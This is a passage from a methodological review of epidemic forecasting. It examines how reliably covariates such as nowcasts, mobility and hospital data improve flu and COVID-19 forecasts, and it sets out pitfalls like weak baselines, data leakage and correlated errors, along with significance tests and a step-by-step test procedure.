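| Left blank | 0.368 |
| Filled with a nowcast | 0.402 |
| Filled with the true value | 0.442 |

The nowcast gave 46% of the improvement that knowing the missing week's true value would have given (0.034 of 0.074). That gain was still useful, since the same difference separated first place from seventh in CDC's 2016/17 forecasting challenge. The benefit was largest for forecasts one week ahead and shrank at longer horizons. Forecasts of the height and timing of the season's peak improved only slightly, even when the missing week's true value was used.

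In December and early January, when flu usually rises quickly and nowcasts would have been most useful, some short-term forecasts were less accurate with the nowcast than without it. Adding the true value, which the nowcast estimates, helped in every week of the season, so better nowcasts could have avoided the problem.

A nowcast of claims or test data might restore more than 46%, because a claims nowcast starts from a partial figure, while Osthus and colleagues had no figure for the missing week. But it might also restore less, because a covariate affects a case forecast less directly than the latest value of the target does, which leaves less to restore.

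### Models that learn from past revisions

A model can learn from the whole history of revisions instead of correcting each series separately. *Back2Future*, the neural network by Kamarthi and colleagues, does this to adjust another model's forecasts. It identifies series with similar revision patterns and predicts how the newest values will change. It then combines this prediction with the other model's past forecasts and errors to raise or lower that model's new forecast.

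The researchers tested it on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in US states from January to June 2021. It lowered the mean absolute error of the hub's ensemble by 5.3% two weeks ahead and by 4.4% four weeks ahead. For DeepCOVID, the neural network described earlier, the reduction was about 10% at both horizons. Simpler correction methods that did not use the covariates' revision histories made the forecasts worse in almost every case.

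A version that used revision histories but ignored the other model's past forecasts did much less, changing the error by between −2.4% and +1.8%. Most of the improvement therefore required both kinds of information. The full network also received 20 covariates that the simpler methods lacked. Kamarthi and colleagues did not test a version with the covariates' first-published values but no revision history, so some of the gain may come from the covariates themselves. The target was deaths, whose first figures were only about 5% off on average, and case counts might behave differently.

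In a September 2026 paper, Ahmed proposes giving the pretrained model Chronos-2 the age of each value and the size of its past revisions. Ahmed had not yet tested this with Chronos-2 or on real economic data. The only results come from much simpler models on artificial monthly series.

In the first of these artificial tests, adding revision data to a linear model lowered the error for the settled value from 0.748 to 0.717. But over five more runs with different random numbers, it raised the average error by 22%, from 1.007 to 1.231. The added inputs gave the linear model more weights to estimate from a short history. A model that assumes publication errors fade over time had a lower average error, 0.918, but the artificial data followed the same assumption.

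## What else makes published gains unreliable, and how should a covariate be tested?

A study can use vintage data and still overstate what a covariate adds. Often the univariate model used for comparison is poor, or the test covers too few weeks to rule out luck.

*Improving COVID-19 Forecasting using eXogenous Variables* (Toutiaee, Sivaraja and colleagues, 2021) is a useful case because it lists the errors for every horizon. It forecasts daily US deaths, not cases, up to 14 days ahead. Its best national model was SARIMAX, an ARIMA model with a weekly pattern and extra inputs. The inputs here were the numbers of COVID-19 patients in hospital and in intensive care.

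The abstract reports an average improvement of 59%, but over a graph neural network that used mobility data. Adding hospital data to a SARIMA model reduced the error by 35%, from 22.5% to 14.5%. When the researchers forecast each state and added up the results, the hospital data reduced the error by only 4%, from 20.8% to 20.0%. It made the state forecasts less accurate at seven of the 14 horizons.

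### Weak univariate models

Some studies have no univariate model for comparison. Abrar and colleagues name two from 2021, one by Kuo and Fu and one by da Silva and colleagues, that predicted cases from mobility data but did not test the same model without that data.

Others use a baseline that is easy to beat. The simplest baseline in Toutiaee and colleagues' paper repeats the latest daily count. Reported deaths follow a weekly cycle, so a Sunday count is a poor forecast for Wednesday. The table gives the percentage errors of the national forecasts.

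| Days ahead | Latest count repeated | SARIMA | SARIMAX with hospital data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 53.5 | 19.1 | 15.5 |
| 7 | 18.2 | 20.5 | 14.0 |
| 11 | 53.6 | 25.8 | 14.3 |
| 14 | 24.3 | 26.9 | 15.2 |

At 7 and 14 days ahead, the latest count comes from the same weekday as the target, and repeating it was more accurate than SARIMA. Repeating the latest count from the target's weekday at every horizon would probably have given an average error of about 21%, slightly lower than SARIMA's 22.5%. The hospital data therefore improved a univariate model that was no better than a simple weekly rule.

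A simple baseline can also be hard to beat. *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2023) fitted a quadratic curve to the last five weekly totals of US deaths and extended it. None of the eight hub teams it evaluated forecast deaths one week ahead better than this curve, and the curve was often significantly better.

### Choices made after seeing the results

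Toutiaee and colleagues write that they got their best results by trying several combinations of hospital data. If they compared the combinations on the test period, the best one may have won partly by luck. They moved the forecast date forward two weeks at a time through 140 test days, so each national error in the table is an average of only about ten forecasts. The gain almost disappeared in the state forecasts. They suggest that the best national combination may not suit every state, which could explain the drop, but a lucky choice of combination would have had the same effect.

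The risk of a false positive grows quickly with the number of candidates tested. Ten mobility datasets with five possible lags each make 50 candidates. Suppose all 50 are useless and each has a 5% chance of passing a significance test by luck. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass in 92% of studies. Mobility series resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5%.

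Researchers can also choose a favourable test period, even unintentionally. In Abrar and colleagues' data, a test in July 2020 would have shown a clear gain from mobility, but one in September would have shown none. Lyu and colleagues list four earlier papers on forecasting epidemics across regions, none of which repeated its test from successive dates. Coroneo and colleagues split their 40 weeks into two halves because the errors became more variable. The hub's combined forecast did better than their curve at longer horizons in both halves, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* examines the related problem of testing a method on too few or unrepresentative datasets.

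Researchers may also tune the model with the covariate more carefully than the model without it. In the state forecasts of Toutiaee and colleagues, a regression that penalizes large weights had the lowest error, 17.6%. They attribute its lead over SARIMAX to its longer history of 14 days and better protection against overfitting, not to better data. They list the settings of the models with hospital data but not those of SARIMA, so it is unclear whether SARIMA was tuned as carefully. In neural forecasting, *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* shows that choices treated as implementation details can affect accuracy more than the type of network layer under study.

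### Future values of the covariate

A model can also receive covariate values from after the forecast date, as in Ilin and colleagues' mobility forecasts. They explain that officials would compare policies by running such a model with different assumptions about future mobility. This is a reasonable way to estimate what will happen under each assumption. But the model's accuracy when given actual future mobility does not show how well it would forecast cases without that data.

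Sometimes the source of the future values is unclear. Toutiaee and colleagues' SARIMAX equation needs the hospital numbers for the day it predicts, and they do not explain how they obtained them. The errors suggest a possible leak:

| Model | Error 1 day ahead | Error 14 days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SARIMA, no hospital data | 16.0% | 26.9% |
| Penalised regression, hospital data up to the forecast date | 15.6% | 23.0% |
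| SARIMAX, hospital data for the predicted day | 13.3% | 15.2% |

The SARIMAX forecasts were almost as accurate two weeks ahead as one day ahead. Hospital numbers rise before deaths do, which could explain some of this, but the penalised regression also had hospital data and its error grew by almost half. The cause isn't clear from the paper, but when error barely grows with the horizon, it is worth checking where the future covariate values came from.

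### Mobility data that no longer exist

A covariate also has to remain available, but the best-known mobility datasets are no longer updated. Apple's series ends on 13 April 2022, according to Rearc's *COVID-19 Apple Mobility Trends Reports*, a redistributed copy of the data. Google's *Community Mobility Reports* (2022) stopped updating on 15 October 2022, though the old data remain public.

SafeGraph withdrew its data in stages. Its social distancing measures ended on 19 April 2021, and it stopped supplying datasets to eligible researchers in July 2022, according to *SafeGraph*, a guide by Carnegie Mellon's Delphi group. The company announced in *Weekly Patterns* that its data on visits to places would no longer be available from the start of 2023.

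Researchers can still use the archived data to study 2020, but forecasters need a replacement to run those models today. A replacement may count different trips or cover different people, so the old weights may not fit it. Lyu and colleagues left mobility out of their benchmark partly because such data are not always available, citing the end of SafeGraph's updates as an example.

### Why many forecasts can be weak evidence

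The Carnegie Mellon test of five indicators produced almost a million forecasts per model (206 dates × 306 regions × 15 horizons). These forecasts cover only 29 weeks of one epidemic, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

A holiday or a new variant can raise cases across the country, and a covariate that picks up the change then improves the forecasts for many regions at once. Because these improvements share a cause, gains in 306 regions are closer to one success than to 306 independent ones.

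Forecasts with overlapping horizons also predict some of the same outcomes. A forecast made on 1 November for three weeks ahead and one made on 8 November for two weeks ahead are both for 22 November. A single unexpected event can cause errors in forecasts for different dates. If a lockdown begins on 15 November, every forecast made before then for the following weeks is likely to be too high.

In this illustrative example, a covariate lowers the average error by 3% over 50 states and 26 weeks, which gives 1,300 forecasts. The gain in state $s$ and week $w$, as a percentage of the univariate model's average error, is

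$$d_{s,w} = 3 + u_w + e_{s,w}$$

where $u_w$ is luck that all states share in that week, with a standard deviation of 10, and $e_{s,w}$ is luck specific to one state and week, with a standard deviation of 30. The shared part is small. The gains of two states in the same week have a correlation of only 0.1. The variance of the average gain is

$$\frac{10^2}{26} + \frac{30^2}{1300} = 3.85 + 0.69 = 4.54$$

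The square root of this is a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Someone who treated all 1,300 forecasts as independent would get 0.9.

| How the errors are treated | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,300 independent | 0.9 | 1.3% to 4.7% |
| Grouped by week, weeks independent | 2.1 | −1.4% to 7.4% |
| Grouped by week, neighbouring weeks correlated at 0.5 | 3.6 | About −4% to 10% |

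The first interval makes the gain look certain. The other two include zero, so the covariate may even have made the forecasts worse.

Adding places would barely reduce the standard error, because it shrinks only the second term of the variance. With 3,000 counties instead of 50 states, and the same amount of chance variation in each, the standard error would fall from 2.1 to 2.0. Adding weeks would help much more. A gain of 3% would be clearly distinguishable from chance after about a year if the weeks were independent, and after about three years with the correlation in the last row.

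### Testing the difference

The standard test for comparing two forecasts is the *Diebold–Mariano test*. It works with the difference between the two models' errors in each period, so it does not depend on how either model works. For a covariate, $d_t$ is the univariate model's score in week $t$, averaged over all regions, minus the covariate model's score. With $T$ weeks and an average difference $\bar d$, the test statistic is

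$$DM = \frac{\sqrt{T}\,\bar d}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{M} w_k\,\hat\gamma_k$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the weekly differences, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is their covariance with the differences $k$ weeks earlier. The weights $w_k$ shrink as $k$ grows. If weeks when the covariate helps tend to follow one another, $\hat\sigma$ grows and the result becomes less certain. Averaging the differences over regions first accounts for the waves that regions share.

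With many weeks, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. With few weeks, $\hat\sigma$ is uncertain, so this threshold is too low. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes software for such tests, reproduces results on economic forecasts in which the standard test found significant differences but corrected versions did not.

Coroneo and colleagues use a higher threshold that depends on $b = M/T$, the number of lags divided by the number of weeks:

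$$q(b) = 1.96 + 2.9694\,b + 0.4160\,b^2 - 0.5324\,b^3$$

They set $M$ to the square root of $T$, rounded down. For 26 weeks this gives 5 lags and a threshold of 2.54.

The European hub evaluation, *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, did not use the test because it was unclear how to apply it across many models. A test of one covariate compares only two models, so this problem does not arise.

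The test loses power when two models differ only during a very short period, even if the difference is very large (*Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, 2024). So a covariate that helps only in the first few weeks of a wave could fail the test.

Resampling by blocks of time is an alternative that needs no formula for the variance. For the 26 weeks in the example, it works like this:

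1. Divide the weeks into blocks of, say, four consecutive weeks, and keep all the states together within each week.
2. Draw blocks at random, with repetition, until they add up to about 26 weeks.
3. Calculate the average gain in this artificial period.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an interval for the gain.

Keeping the weeks in blocks preserves most of the correlation between neighbouring weeks. Lyu and colleagues similarly resampled whole months. But 26 weeks contain only six or seven such blocks, so the interval is rough. Resampling also can't show how the covariate would perform in a kind of wave absent from the data.

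### A test procedure

The study by McDonald and colleagues already includes many of the following steps and is a good template.

1. Choose the covariate, its lags, the horizons and the score before looking at the test period. If there are several candidates, choose between them on earlier data. This prevents the researcher from reporting only the luckiest combination.

2. Build a good AR model and a flat-line baseline. Tune the AR model's lags and training period, and try logarithms of the case counts. This guards against a gain that better use of past cases would also have brought. McDonald and colleagues deliberately left out such tuning, along with holiday adjustments and corrections for outliers, so a better AR model might have reduced the gains they found. The flat line shows whether either model is useful at all.

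3. Add one covariate to the same AR model and change nothing else. Both versions should also get the same tuning effort, so that a better model does not pass for better data. Lyu and colleagues gave every model the same 12 past observations and chose its settings only once, on the first training period.

4. Use vintage data, which rules out later corrections and unpublished values. If the model needs future values of the covariate, forecast them or hold them constant.

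5. Forecast from many dates over several waves. The waves should differ in season, variant and restrictions, because a covariate can be helpful in one wave and misleading in the next.

6. Run a noise control with random values, which guards against gains that come merely from having extra inputs. For weather data, also try another year's values, in case the covariate only stands in for the date.

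7. Score rising, flat and falling periods separately. An average can hide a covariate that helps in quiet months but makes forecasts worse at the start of a wave.

8. Report the size of the difference and its uncertainty, using the Diebold–Mariano test or blocks of time. This guards against treating thousands of related forecasts as independent evidence.

9. Compare the gain with the cost of the data, including licence fees, staff time and the risk that the supply ends. A small gain may not justify a subscription. Keeping the AR model running provides a replacement if the data stop.

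### What a simple test can miss

Adding a covariate to an AR model may not improve its forecasts even though the covariate contains useful information. In a linear model, an extra restaurant visit has the same effect whether the restaurant is full or empty. A richer model can let the effect depend on crowding and on how many visitors are infected.

Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City*, built such a model for 42 neighbourhoods. They argue that ordinary mobility measures often fail because they do not measure contact. In their model, the infection risk in a type of place, such as restaurants, is

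$$\lambda = v\, d^{\,a}\, \tau^{\,b}\, \frac{I}{N}$$

where $d$ is the number of daily visitors per square metre, $\tau$ is the average length of a visit, $I/N$ is the infected share of the people there, and $v$ is a factor for the type of place. They estimated $a$ at 0.30 and $b$ at 0.13. Doubling the crowding therefore raises the risk by 23%, and doubling the length of visits raises it by 9%.

This model did better than three simpler ones in retrospective forecasts of neighbourhood cases in 2020. This is evidence that foot-traffic data can be more useful than a linear test suggests, but the simpler models also differed in structure, which may explain part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues estimated $a$ and $b$ from cases between March and early June 2020, so any forecasts for those months would have used later data indirectly. The foot-traffic data came from SafeGraph, so a forecaster today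 would need another source.

*Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* includes a more direct comparison, using an epidemic model that was used in Austin, Texas, from May 2020. Removing mobility data from the model made its forecast ranges significantly wider, so they contained more of the outcomes but were less useful for planning. The four models in the study had similar overall scores, but the one with mobility data had the best combination of accuracy and precision around surges.

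McDonald and colleagues accept that a model might extract more from the data if it included interactions between inputs, used several indicators at once or had separate weights for each place. They doubt that this would change their main conclusion that the gains are clear but modest.

This can be tested by applying the same procedure to the richer model, with and without the covariate. The version without it should keep every other feature, including any nonlinear use of past cases. A richer model also has more settings to choose, so it is even more important to fix them before the test period. A practical first step would be to add a single interaction to the AR model, such as mobility multiplied by current cases.
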